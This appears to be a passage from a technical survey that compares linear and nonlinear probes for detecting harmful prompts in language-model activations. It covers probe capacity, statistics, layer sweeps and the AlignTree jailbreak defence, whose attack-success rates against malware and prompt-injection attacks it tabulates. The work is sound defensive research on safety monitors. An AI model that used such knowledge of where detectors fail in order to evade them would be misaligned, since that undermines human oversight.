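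Oldfield and colleagues note that *A Non-linear Structural Probe* (White et al., 2021) had already proposed a polynomial kernel as a nonlinear probe. A kernel is a function that compares two activations. The usual polynomial kernel, $K(x,x')=(x\cdot x'+1)^k$, gives the same result as listing every product of up to $k$ coordinates for each activation, with suitable weights, and taking the dot product of the two lists. It saves a great deal of computation by never building the lists. But because the kernel never computes the terms separately, one can't stop after the second degree or see which pairs of coordinates mattered.

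### RBF and MLP probes

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures how close two activations are:

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2},\qquad s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x)+b .$$

An RBF-kernel SVM scores a new prompt by its similarity to the training prompts. Nearby harmful prompts raise the score and nearby harmless ones lower it. Training chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to minimise the SVM loss from before, with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jK(x_i,x_j)$ as the penalty. On the four-point example, the probe's score rises around each harmful point and falls around each harmless one.

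The flexibility of this probe depends largely on the width parameter $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is very large, the similarity between any two different training prompts is close to zero, and the probe can memorise any labels. If it is very small, the boundary is nearly flat over the range of the data. Sensible values depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose each activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two activations then averages 8,192, so with $\gamma=1$ the similarity of two typical prompts is $e^{-8192}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The probe would learn nothing it could apply to a new prompt. With $\gamma=1/4096$, the similarity is about 0.14.

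In *AlignTree*, Goren and colleagues trained a separate RBF-kernel SVM for each layer at each of eight token positions (the first three and last five tokens of the prompt). They kept half as many SVMs as the model has layers, choosing the most accurate on validation data. For a 32-layer model, that means training 256 SVMs and keeping 16. A random forest, a collection of small decision trees, combines their outputs with projections onto the refusal direction.

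An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

$$s(x)=v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Ux+c)+b,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t).$$

Each row of $U$ acts as a small linear probe whose output is cut off at zero, and $v$ weights the outputs. The resulting boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. Two hidden units are enough for the bomb and smoke alarm, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)-1=|x_1+x_2|-1,$$

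which is $+1$ for the harmful requests and $-1$ for the harmless ones. Researchers usually train MLP probes with the logistic loss and weight decay, which plays the role of the penalty. Unlike the objectives for logistic regression and SVMs, this one can have many local minima, so two runs that start from different random weights may end with different probes.

### Counting parameters

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a common size for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes compare as follows:

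| Probe or term | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 |
| MLP probe with 8 hidden units | 32,785 |
| One quadratic term of rank 64 | 262,208 |
| Full quadratic term | about 8.4 million |

The linear probe has one weight per coordinate and a constant. The MLP has $8\times4{,}096$ weights into the hidden layer, 8 hidden-layer constants, 8 output weights and an output constant. The rank-64 term has 64 directions of 4,096 numbers each and 64 coefficients. The full quadratic term needs one weight for each distinct pair of coordinates, including squares, for a total of $4{,}096\times4{,}097/2$. A full cubic term would need about 11.5 billion weights, more than the language model itself has. An RBF-kernel SVM has no fixed count because it stores every training activation with a nonzero coefficient. Storing a thousand activations takes about 4.1 million numbers.

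For each degree of the polynomial, Oldfield and colleagues trained an MLP with as close as possible to the same number of parameters. At this activation size, the MLP has about 65 hidden units to match the second-degree polynomial and about 257 to match the fifth-degree one, which has just over a million parameters. This is a fair way to compare an MLP with a polynomial, but not to compare either with the linear probe, which is at least 65 times smaller.

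Parameter count is also only a rough guide to a probe's capacity. A large probe trained with a heavy regularization penalty can behave almost like a small one, while a linear probe has more capacity than its size suggests.

### Why a linear probe is not weak

In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, meaning that the points don't line up in some special way, such as three on one line. To see why, pick any labels $y_i$ and try to solve

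$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,d+1 .$$

These are $d+1$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns, since $w$ has $d$ coordinates and $b$ adds one more. General position guarantees a solution. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore sort 4,097 prompts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. With twice as many prompts, 8,194, exactly half of all possible labellings are still linearly separable. A random labelling becomes almost impossible to fit only when the number of prompts is well above that.

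Gao and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate real activations with no errors on the training data, using six datasets and all 28 layers of a model. They found such a boundary for 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual statements, to all 28 for a set of sarcastic and serious headlines. None of the datasets consists of harmful requests to a chatbot, though one of them, HateXplain, is about hate speech. Their SVM software sometimes stopped before it had converged, so they treat the result as a diagnostic and not as proof. This mostly affects the 16 failures, because finding a boundary with no errors is enough to show that the data are separable.

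Perfect separation of the training data is weak evidence that a probe will work on new prompts. HateXplain was separable at 26 of the 28 layers, yet the best-tuned linear probes in the same paper reached only 74% to 79% on held-out examples, depending on the model. A claim that harmful and harmless activations "are linearly separable" is therefore nearly uninformative if it is based on a few thousand training prompts or fewer. The claim is more informative for WildGuardMix, where an 80% training split has about 69,000 prompts, because a linear probe can't fit arbitrary labels for that many. An MLP with a million parameters still has about 15 per prompt.

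XOR patterns are also rarer in high dimensions than in two. A flat boundary fails to separate the average activations for the four kinds of request about bombs and smoke alarms only if the straight segment joining the two harmful averages meets the segment joining the two harmless ones. Two segments can easily meet in a plane, but they almost never meet by chance in 4,096 dimensions. They do meet, exactly at their midpoints, if the model represents each request by adding one vector for the action and one for the object. A linear probe is therefore bound to fail on an XOR label when the model stores its features in the most linear way possible. If the model adds anything that depends on the particular combination of action and object, the segments no longer meet and a linear probe can separate the averages, although the difference may be too small to detect among the other variation between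 prompts.

### Running the comparison

Both probes should receive the same activations from the same prompts, with the same input scaling and the same training, validation and test sets. Gao and colleagues subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training set alone so that no information about the test prompts leaks into the probe. Without scaling, the penalty on large weights affects some coordinates more than others, because a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. High-degree polynomials are especially sensitive to scale, since a projection of 10 becomes 100,000 when raised to the fifth power.

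*AlignTree* contains one comparison that meets this standard and one that doesn't. Goren and colleagues tested their defence with only the refusal direction and with only the RBF-kernel SVMs. These versions differ in much more than the shape of the boundary. The refusal direction is a difference between averages, selected for its effect on the model's behaviour and applied only at the last token. The SVMs are fitted directly to the labels, at eight positions. Another version keeps the whole system but gives the SVMs a linear kernel, so comparing it with the original comes much closer to isolating the effect of a curved boundary.

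How the data are split can also change the result. On CounterFact, the tuned linear probe of Gao and colleagues beat a nonlinear probe called xRFM by 1.94 percentage points when statements about the same subject could appear in both training and test data. When they kept all statements about a subject in the same set, the lead fell to 0.01 points. The linear probe rose from 84.3% to about 85.8%, and xRFM rose from 82.3% to almost exactly the same score, so sharing subjects between training and test data had apparently not helped either probe.

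Each probe also needs its own search for the right amount of regularisation. The same experiments show how much depends on this. Averaged over six models and six datasets, xRFM had an accuracy of 86.4%. Its lead over a linear probe depended on how the linear probe had been fitted:

| Linear probe | Accuracy | Lead of xRFM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 82.7% | 3.7 points |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty | 83.6% | 2.8 points |
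| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 86.6% | −0.3 points |

The preset penalty is a fairly reasonable choice, since it is equivalent to the default in scikit-learn, which many researchers use for logistic regression. Anyone who kept that default would have found a nonlinear advantage of almost three points, but tuning the penalty removes it. Tuning had a larger effect on HateXplain with Qwen2.5-32B, where the untuned linear probe scored 68.3% and the tuned linear probe and xRFM both scored 75.9%.

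The last row of the table may slightly favor the linear probe. After choosing the penalty, Gao and colleagues refitted their linear probe on the training and validation data together, but they kept xRFM's original procedure, which fits on the training data only. A stricter comparison would refit both probes or neither.

The probes have different settings, so the searches don't have to be identical, but each should cover a wide enough range. Gao and colleagues tried 100 penalty strengths for the linear probe, over six orders of magnitude. Oldfield and colleagues tried six, over five orders of magnitude. For each MLP and polynomial probe, they tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training). If the best value is the largest or smallest one tried, the range was probably too narrow. The best settings also depend on the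 amount of data. Oldfield and colleagues worked only with large datasets and expect nonlinear probes to need stronger regularisation on small ones.

The comparison should include MLPs of several sizes, because testing only one reveals little about how much nonlinearity the task needs. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. They started with an MLP with 1,000 hidden units and also tried 45, 10, 4 and 2. Accuracy was 97.3% with 1,000 units and 97.2% with 10, and a linear probe also reached 97.2%. Nearly all the larger MLP's capacity was unnecessary, and it was a disadvantage on the control tasks they designed to measure memorisation. In the main comparison of Oldfield and colleagues, the smallest nonlinear MLP would have about 65 hidden units at 4,096 dimensions. If a nonlinear probe beats the linear one on harmful prompts, it would be useful to know whether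 2 or 8 units are enough.

Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance, but only for the steps the seed controls. The penalised logistic objective has only one minimum, so a linear probe trained to convergence should come out the same every time. If the seed changes only the starting weights, the scores will therefore vary for the MLP but hardly at all for the linear probe, and they won't reflect the uncertainty from drawing one set of test prompts rather than another. Gao and colleagues used five seeds to redraw the split itself and compared the probes on the same split each time. On CounterFact with subjects kept together, the difference between the probes was 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.59 to 0.61. Five splits could not reliably have revealed a gap of half a point, even with results averaged over six models.

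Finally, researchers should choose the layer on validation data. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.90 at each of 32 layers and the test set has 200 prompts. The measured accuracy at any one layer has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 0.94 on average by chance. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows with every additional setting chosen by test score. A nonlinear probe usually has more settings to choose. An early version of *RAPTOR* reported each probe's highest test accuracy over all layers. In the current version, Gao and colleagues select the layer by validation accuracy and report the test accuracy there.

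They also report the average over all layers, which can lead to a different conclusion. On a dataset of statements about cities, split so that all statements about a city were in the same set, the linear probe and xRFM both scored 99.4% at their selected layers, but xRFM led by 1.3 points when scores were averaged over layers. At the selected layers, both probes were too close to 100% to differ by much.

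## Measured accuracy by probe, model and layer

The main evidence on how much more accurate nonlinear probes are than linear ones comes from Oldfield and colleagues, who trained linear, quadratic, MLP and polynomial probes to detect harmful prompts from the activations of four models. Gemma 3 27B is instruction-tuned, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.2 3B are base models.

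### Four models and two datasets

The researchers tried two layers in each model (32 and 40 in Gemma and Qwen, 16 and 20 in the other two) and reported each kind of probe at the layer where it had the higher F1 on validation data. Each probe's input was the residual stream averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the scores are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. For Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters, the quadratic probe has 344,129, and the MLP and the fifth-degree polynomial have about 1.38 million each.

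The first four columns of numbers below give F1 on the test set, out of 100. The last two give the MLP's lead over the linear probe.

| Dataset and model | Linear | Quadratic (bilinear) | MLP | Polynomial | MLP lead, validation | MLP lead, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, Gemma | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| WildGuardMix, Qwen | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 1.80 | −0.05 |
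| WildGuardMix, gpt-oss | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 2.02 | 0.53 |
| BeaverTails, Gemma | 82.28 | 82.97 | 82.89 | 83.08 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen | 80.21 | 82.98 | 82.96 | 83.00 | 3.65 | 2.75 |
| BeaverTails, gpt-oss | 80.86 | 82.91 | 82.83 | 82.91 | 2.22 | 1.97 |
| BeaverTails, Llama | 80.84 | 82.92 | 83.01 | 83.05 | 2.80 | 2.17 |

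On the WildGuardMix test set, the gain from using a nonlinear probe was small and varied by model. The MLP beat the linear probe by 1.16 points on gpt-oss and by about half a point on Gemma and Llama, but did not beat it on Qwen. The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, though by only 0.04 points on Qwen. The quadratic probe was the best of the four probes on Llama and the worst on Qwen.

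The models ranked differently on the validation set, where the MLP's largest leads were on the two base models. Those leads shrank the most on the test set. Every probe lost 9 to 13 points of F1 between validation and test, but on the base models the MLP lost more than the linear probe (12.1 points against 10.2 on Qwen, and 13.4 against 11.9 on Llama). Some of what the MLP had learned evidently applied only to prompts and labels like those in the training set.

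The gains over the linear probe are larger and more consistent on BeaverTails. The quadratic probe led the linear probe by an average of 1.90 points, compared with 1.88 for an MLP with about four times as many parameters, so products of two coordinates were enough to obtain essentially all of the gain.

The twelve nonlinear scores on BeaverTails all fall between 82.83 and 83.08, although the models range from 3 to 30 billion parameters. The dataset's conflicting labels seem to set a ceiling at about this level. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes therefore varies across models almost entirely because the linear score does. On Gemma, the linear probe came within a point of the apparent ceiling, so a nonlinear probe could improve on it only slightly.

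Some of these comparisons change both the probe and the layer. On BeaverTails with gpt-oss, for example, the linear probe used layer 16 and the MLP used layer 20. This is reasonable for choosing a detector, but the accuracy gap can't be attributed to the shape of the decision boundary alone.

Oldfield and colleagues also tested how much curvature is useful. When they extended the polynomial for Gemma to the tenth degree, the scores levelled off. When they restricted it to a single direction per degree, it often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe. One direction would have been enough for the bomb and smoke alarm problem, so the gain on real prompts probably doesn't come from one simple pattern like that.

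### How much of a gap could be chance

If a probe classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independent test prompts correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is 0.8 percentage points for $p=0.87$ and about 1,700 prompts, as on the WildGuardMix test set, and 0.2 points for $p=0.83$ and 30,000 prompts, the size of the BeaverTails test set. F1 has no equally simple formula, but its standard error is similar when harmful and harmless prompts are roughly balanced.

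Averaging over five seeds doesn't reduce this error, because all five probes are tested on the same prompts. The four models also share these test prompts, so they aren't four independent replications.

The 0.8-point figure applies to one probe's score. If the linear probe and the MLP had separate test sets of 1,700 prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.2 points. Testing both on the same prompts usually makes it smaller, because prompts that both probes get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the MLP classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the linear probe does. Then

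$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the probes are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The test computes the probability that $b+c$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements.

Suppose the MLP leads by nine prompts out of 1,700, or 0.53 percentage points. If it alone is right on 12 prompts and the linear probe alone is right on 3, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. If the counts are 60 and 51, the gap is the same, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 45% of the time. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to publish the disagreement counts or, better, each probe's decision on each prompt.

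Even without those counts, one can estimate how rarely the two probes would have to disagree for the published gaps to reach the usual 5% significance level. If F1 points are treated as accuracy points, the MLP's lead of 1.16 on gpt-oss corresponds to about 20 prompts. For that lead to be significant, the probes could disagree on at most about 100 of the 1,700 prompts, which is plausible. The lead of 0.53 on Llama corresponds to nine prompts, so they could disagree on at most about 20, which would be surprisingly few for two probes that each make well over 200 errors. The half-point leads on WildGuardMix are therefore probably too small to distinguish from chance, while the lead on gpt-oss may be real.

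Small differences in accuracy can't be statistically significant on a small test set. McNemar's test compares two probes on the prompts that only one of them classifies correctly, and it needs at least six such prompts to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, even if the same probe were right every time, the result would happen by chance one time in 16. Six prompts out of 200 is three percentage points. The difference between 99% and 100% on HarmBench, mentioned earlier, was only two prompts, which is too few to be significant.

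The BeaverTails gaps look much safer, but the standard error of 0.2 is too small because it assumes all 30,000 rows are independent. The full dataset has about 20 rows per distinct prompt. If the test set had the same ratio and all the rows for a prompt were right or wrong together, it would be equivalent to about 1,500 independent examples, and the standard error would be 1.0. The true standard error should be between 0.2 and 1.0. Even after this correction, the leads of about 2 to 2.75 points on Qwen, gpt-oss and Llama are probably too large to be sampling noise, but the 0.61-point lead on Gemma might not be.

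McNemar's test compares accuracies. To compare F1 scores, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes both scores. For BeaverTails, it should sample whole prompts with all their rows. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare detectors and reported that improvements of at least 0.5 points of F1 were significant. No such threshold can hold for every test set, because half a point on a small one can be very few prompts. It is only about two on XSTest, one of the paper's eight benchmarks, which has 450 prompts.

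### Which prompts benefit

An average gain of one point can include much larger gains on some kinds of prompt. Oldfield and colleagues broke down WildGuardMix test accuracy by type of harm for Gemma at layer 40. The polynomial probe improved on the linear one by almost 10 points in two categories: individuals' private information, and social stereotypes and discrimination.

Chance has probably inflated these gains, because they are the largest among many categories and each category contains only a fraction of the 1,700 prompts. If a category had 80 prompts and a probe got 80% of them right, the standard error of its score would be about 4.5 points. It's still plausible that stereotypes are hard for a linear probe. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted one harm direction at each layer of several other models and measured how closely prompts aligned with it. For jailbreaks, the alignment typically became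 strong around layer 7 and then rose fairly steadily, but for social stereotypes it became strong only around layer 19 and rose less consistently. They suggest that diffuse harms may need several directions. But a linear probe can combine directions, so this doesn't establish that such harms require a nonlinear probe.

The prompts that benefit from nonlinear terms also tend to be the ones the linear probe was unsure about. Oldfield and colleagues tested a cascade that adds a higher-degree term only when the estimated probability of harm is close to 50%. Even when the range that counted as close was fairly narrow, the cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe, because most prompts didn't need the nonlinear terms.

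The same researchers then took probes trained on WildGuardMix, again for Gemma at layer 40, and tested them on two other datasets without retraining. ToxicChat consists of user prompts labeled for toxicity, and the OpenAI moderation set contains text that isn't always in the form of a prompt. Instead of the ordinary MLP probe, this comparison used an early-exit MLP, which has a separate output after each of its layers so that it can also stop early. The published rates imply these counts:

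| Dataset and probe | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, linear | 288 of 366 | 591 of 4,717 |
| ToxicChat, early-exit MLP | 303 of 366 | 475 of 4,717 |
| ToxicChat, polynomial | 301 of 366 | 377 of 4,717 |
| OpenAI moderation, linear | 446 of 522 | 378 of 1,158 |
| OpenAI moderation, early-exit MLP | 468 of 522 | 399 of 1,158 |
| OpenAI moderation, polynomial | 470 of 522 | 370 of 1,158 |

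On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe had an F1 of 57.7 and the linear probe 46.3, a much larger gap than any in the main comparison. The gap in accuracy was smaller, with 91.3% for the polynomial probe and 86.8% for the linear probe. F1 exaggerates the difference because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic. The polynomial probe still classified 227 more prompts correctly, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test no matter how often the two probes disagreed.

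The polynomial probe caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms, so the improvement is not just due to where the threshold fell. Moving the linear probe's threshold could have improved one of these numbers only by worsening the other. The same holds on the OpenAI set, where the polynomial probe caught 24 more harmful items and flagged 8 fewer harmless ones. The early-exit MLP caught 22 more harmful items than the linear probe but flagged 21 more harmless ones, a net gain of one correct decision out of 1,680. Lowering the linear probe's threshold might have had much the same effect.

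All the probes raised many false alarms on these datasets, which Oldfield and colleagues attribute mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful. For instance, both nonlinear probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that is labeled harmless in ToxicChat. Part of the polynomial probe's advantage may therefore come from a chance match between the new labels and the standard it learned from WildGuardMix. Using layer 40 also put the linear probe at a disadvantage, since its F1 on the WildGuardMix test set was higher at layer 32.

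The gap between probes is much smaller than some other gaps between detectors. On the WildGuardMix test set, the linear probe for Gemma at layer 40 had an F1 of 86.9 and the polynomial probe 88.5, while Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9. The probes had the advantage of training on prompts and labels from the same dataset.

### RBF-kernel SVMs and a larger MLP

*AlignTree*, the jailbreak defence that combines the refusal direction with many RBF-kernel SVMs, compares linear SVMs with a different kind of nonlinear probe. Goren and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that still produced a harmful response, so lower numbers are better. They used attacks from MalwareGen, which asks for malicious code, and PromptInject, which tries to override the model's instructions. These are the results with no defence, with linear SVMs and with RBF-kernel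 SVMs.

| Model and attack set | No defence | Linear SVMs | RBF-kernel SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MalwareGen | 91 | 61 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PromptInject | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MalwareGen | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PromptInject | 43 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MalwareGen | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, PromptInject | 50 | 29 | 40 |

The RBF kernel made a very large difference in one case and little or none in most others. On PromptInject with Gemma, the version with linear SVMs did 11 points better. Goren and colleagues conclude that nonlinear signals improve the defence. The Qwen results support this conclusion, but the Gemma results are evidence against it.

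The 57-point difference on Qwen is far too large to be chance, but the kernel may not explain all of it. A version of the defence that used only projections onto several refusal directions, with no SVMs, reduced attack success on the same test to 29%. RBF-kernel SVMs without the refusal direction reduced it to 33%. Linear signals could therefore block most of these attacks, so the linear SVMs may have failed for some reason other than having linear boundaries.

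The threshold may explain the difference. Goren and colleagues chose it by a score that strongly favours precision, which keeps the defence from blocking harmless requests. For Qwen, neither version blocked any harmless questions in the two sets reported alongside these attacks. The version with linear SVMs might have ranked the malware requests almost as well but placed them just below the threshold, in which case the attack success rate would greatly exaggerate the difference between the probes. An AUROC for each version would show whether this happened. Both versions also pass their signals through a random forest, which is nonlinear, so the ablation compares two nonlinear detectors with different inputs.

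In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer MLP probe on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token. They report that the probe has 12.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes they list add up to 13.9 million. Its F1 was 99.1 on the direct requests in WildJailbreak (a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts), 82.7 on BeaverTails, and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0 (about 26,000 labeled interactions).

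The paper has no linear baseline, so it provides no accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Its conclusion nevertheless describes the safety information in the activations as "organized in linearly separable form". A six-layer MLP can't show this, because it would also succeed if only a complicated nonlinear boundary could separate the classes. The claim may be true, but testing it would require training a logistic regression on the same activations.

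For comparison, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probes scored 80.2 to 82.3 on BeaverTails, and their MLPs scored about 83. The studies differ in their models, tokens and data preparation, so small differences in score mean little. Still, an MLP with roughly ten times as many parameters did no better, which is what we would expect if the labels limited accuracy. The 99.1 on WildJailbreak is also weak evidence for choosing one type of probe over another, because Khatri and colleagues left out the dataset's adversarial prompts, and a linear probe might have done nearly as well on the direct ones.

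### Why the gap might change with depth

Linear probes usually become more accurate over the first part of a model. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of jailbreak mechanisms, their accuracy rose from 76% to 93% with depth. A later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about harm than an earlier one, even when probes on it are more accurate.

Let $H_\ell$ be the activations of all the tokens at layer $\ell$. The model computes the next layer from these and nothing else, so $H_{\ell+1}=f(H_\ell)$ for some fixed function $f$. If a classifier $g$ works well on the later layer, the classifier $g(f(\cdot))$ makes exactly the same decisions from the earlier one. The best possible accuracy therefore can't rise from one layer to the next. In information theory this is a case of the data-processing inequality,

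$$I(Y;H_{\ell+1})\le I(Y;H_\ell),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $Y$ is the harmfulness label. So when a linear probe on the whole layer improves with depth, the information must have become easier to read. An ideal nonlinear probe could have reached the later accuracy from the start. In the *NeuroBreak* case that would mean a gap of at least 17 points at the early layer, if the probe had access to every token and could reproduce what the intervening layers compute. A small MLP can't do that, so the gap one measures in practice could be much smaller.

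The argument doesn't apply directly to most probes, because they receive only one token's activation. At the last token of a chat template, the starting vector is the same for every prompt, so no probe can beat guessing. Attention then adds information from the user's words to that vector. The average of the starting vectors across tokens reflects which words occur and how often, but mostly loses their order. Later layers can add some information about word order and context to the average.

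These two explanations predict different accuracy gaps between MLP and linear probes. If the vector already contains information about harmfulness but in a form that is hard for a linear probe to read, the MLP should do much better in early layers, and the gap should close as the model rearranges the information. If the information is not there yet, both probes should start out poor and improve together. The gap may reopen in late layers, because they prepare the next-token prediction, which doesn't require harmfulness to stay easy for a linear probe to read.

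The layer sweeps by Oldfield and colleagues can test part of this. They trained linear and fifth-degree polynomial probes on WildGuardMix at six layers each of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. These are the F1 scores on validation data:

| Layer | 3B linear | 3B polynomial | 3B gap | 8B linear | 8B polynomial | 8B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.99 | 97.00 | 2.01 | – | – | – |
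| 10 | 95.21 | 97.12 | 1.91 | 96.04 | 97.37 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 95.52 | 97.25 | 1.73 | 96.35 | 97.55 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 95.08 | 97.18 | 2.10 | 96.14 | 97.47 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 94.53 | 96.90 | 2.37 | 95.75 | 97.23 | 1.48 |
| 24 | 94.23 | 96.63 | 2.40 | 95.24 | 97.01 | 1.77 |
| 30 | – | – | – | 94.91 | 96.79 | 1.88 |

In both models, the gap between the probes is smallest at layer 12, where both score highest, and then widens. From layer 12 to the last layer tested, the linear probe's F1 falls about twice as much as the polynomial probe's (1.29 points against 0.62 in the smaller model, and 1.44 against 0.76 in the larger). This fits the prediction that, in late layers, some of the information the linear probe loses is still in the averaged activations, in a form that a nonlinear probe can use.

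The test scores don't show the same clear pattern. At layers 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 of the 3B model, the polynomial's lead was −0.05, 0.28, 0.16, 1.30 and 1.04 points. At layers 10, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the 8B model, it was 0.56, 0.39, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.16 points. With only 1,700 test prompts, differences of this size between layers could easily be noise. The validation scores are less noisy, but related prompts in the training and validation data may have inflated them.

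The sweeps provide little evidence about early layers because in these two models they begin after at least a quarter of the layers, when the linear probe is already within about half a point of its best validation score. At layer 4 of Llama 3.2 1B, the polynomial probe led the linear probe by 3.4 points on validation data and 0.8 on the test set. One would expect a larger validation gap early in a model, but this one may have more to do with the model's size than with depth, since the gap was also wider in the 3B model than in the 8B model at every layer tested in both.

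The sweeps also affect how to interpret the main comparison, which included only layers 16 and 20 for Llama 3.2 3B. The polynomial probe led the linear probe there by 1.24 points on the test set. Had layer 12 been available, it would have been selected for both probes based on validation scores, and the lead at that layer was only 0.16 points. Similarly, the MLP's lead on Gemma was 0.46 points at layer 32 but 1.34 at layer 40, mostly because the linear probe got worse. A nonlinear probe can therefore partly make up for a poor choice of layer, but moving a linear probe to a better layer may achieve nearly as much without adding parameters.

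### Attention, MLP blocks and harmfulness

Weng, He and colleagues (*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, 2026) studied where in a layer harmfulness becomes readable, using 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained linear probes on what each attention block and each MLP block adds to the residual stream, and on the residual stream immediately before and after each addition. They measured activations at the token just before the reply in instruction-tuned models and at the last input token in base models.

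Averaged over layers, probes detected harmful prompts better from the attention outputs than from the MLP outputs in all 36 checkpoints, and the difference was largest in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream raised the probe's AUROC in early layers, while adding the MLP output left it about the same or slightly lower.

An MLP block processes each token separately, so it can't add information about the prompt that the token's vector lacked. It can only make existing information easier to read, and the flat AUROC indicates that the MLP blocks at the last token didn't do so for a linear probe. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, so the early improvement there seems to come mainly from information that attention brings in. If so, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes should be small in the earliest layers. MLP blocks at earlier tokens may still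 have put harmfulness into a linear form before attention copied it to the last token.

The MLP blocks appear to matter more for refusal. Weng and colleagues estimated how much each block pushed the model towards words typical of refusal rather than compliance, and compared this effect on harmful and harmless prompts. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive contribution in the instruction-tuned models, compared with 23% in the base models. A refusal probe may therefore do best at a later layer than a harmfulness probe, and comparing probes at one fixed layer could give different gaps for the two labels.

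Across the 18 pairs, Weng and colleagues found no systematic increase in AUROC after chat training. The larger difference between attention and MLP outputs in tuned models came mainly from a decline in the MLP scores. This is some evidence against the idea that chat training makes harmfulness more linear, which could otherwise explain why the validation gaps in the main comparison were widest for the two base models. The results don't strictly conflict, because Weng and colleagues probed block outputs at a single token, while Oldfield's team probed averages of the residual stream. The main comparison also covered only four models of different sizes and families, so its pattern may be a coincidence.

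Combining layers is another way to improve detection without a complicated boundary in activation space. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with a harm direction at each layer, then summarised the sequence in seven numbers, such as its final value and how steadily it rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP with 32 hidden units scored an average F1 of 86.3 on these numbers, and logistic regression scored 85.3. Using only the first ten layers gave 80.4, compared with 84.9 for the late layers. The one-point gap between the MLP and logistic regression concerns how the seven numbers combine, so it isn't direct evidence about the shape of the boundary at any single layer.

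Their scores also need some caution, because using the first token instead of the last still gave an F1 of 80.6. The first token's activation can't reflect anything that comes after it, and a prompt's opening word is unlikely to reveal that much about whether the request is harmful.

None of these studies trained linear and nonlinear probes side by side through the earliest layers of a large model, where the two explanations differ most. Weng and colleagues' setup would suit this test if an MLP probe were added before and after each block. If an MLP block made harmfulness easier to read, the linear probe's accuracy would rise across that block while a good nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed the same. If attention brought new information to the token, both probes would become more accurate.

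## Using control tasks to separate encoding from memorising

A nonlinear probe may beat a linear one because it is better at memorising. Suppose most of the training prompts containing "bypass" are harmful. A probe that memorises the word's usual label will do well on new prompts containing "bypass", whether or not the model's activations encode harmfulness. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't expose this, because the same words recur there. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise in this way.

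### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang started from a real task, such as part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the activation for one word and predicts one of 45 tags (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on). To make the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so if "run" draws the tag for adjectives, the correct answer for "run" is always "adjective". They trained a second probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and tested it on held-out sentences.

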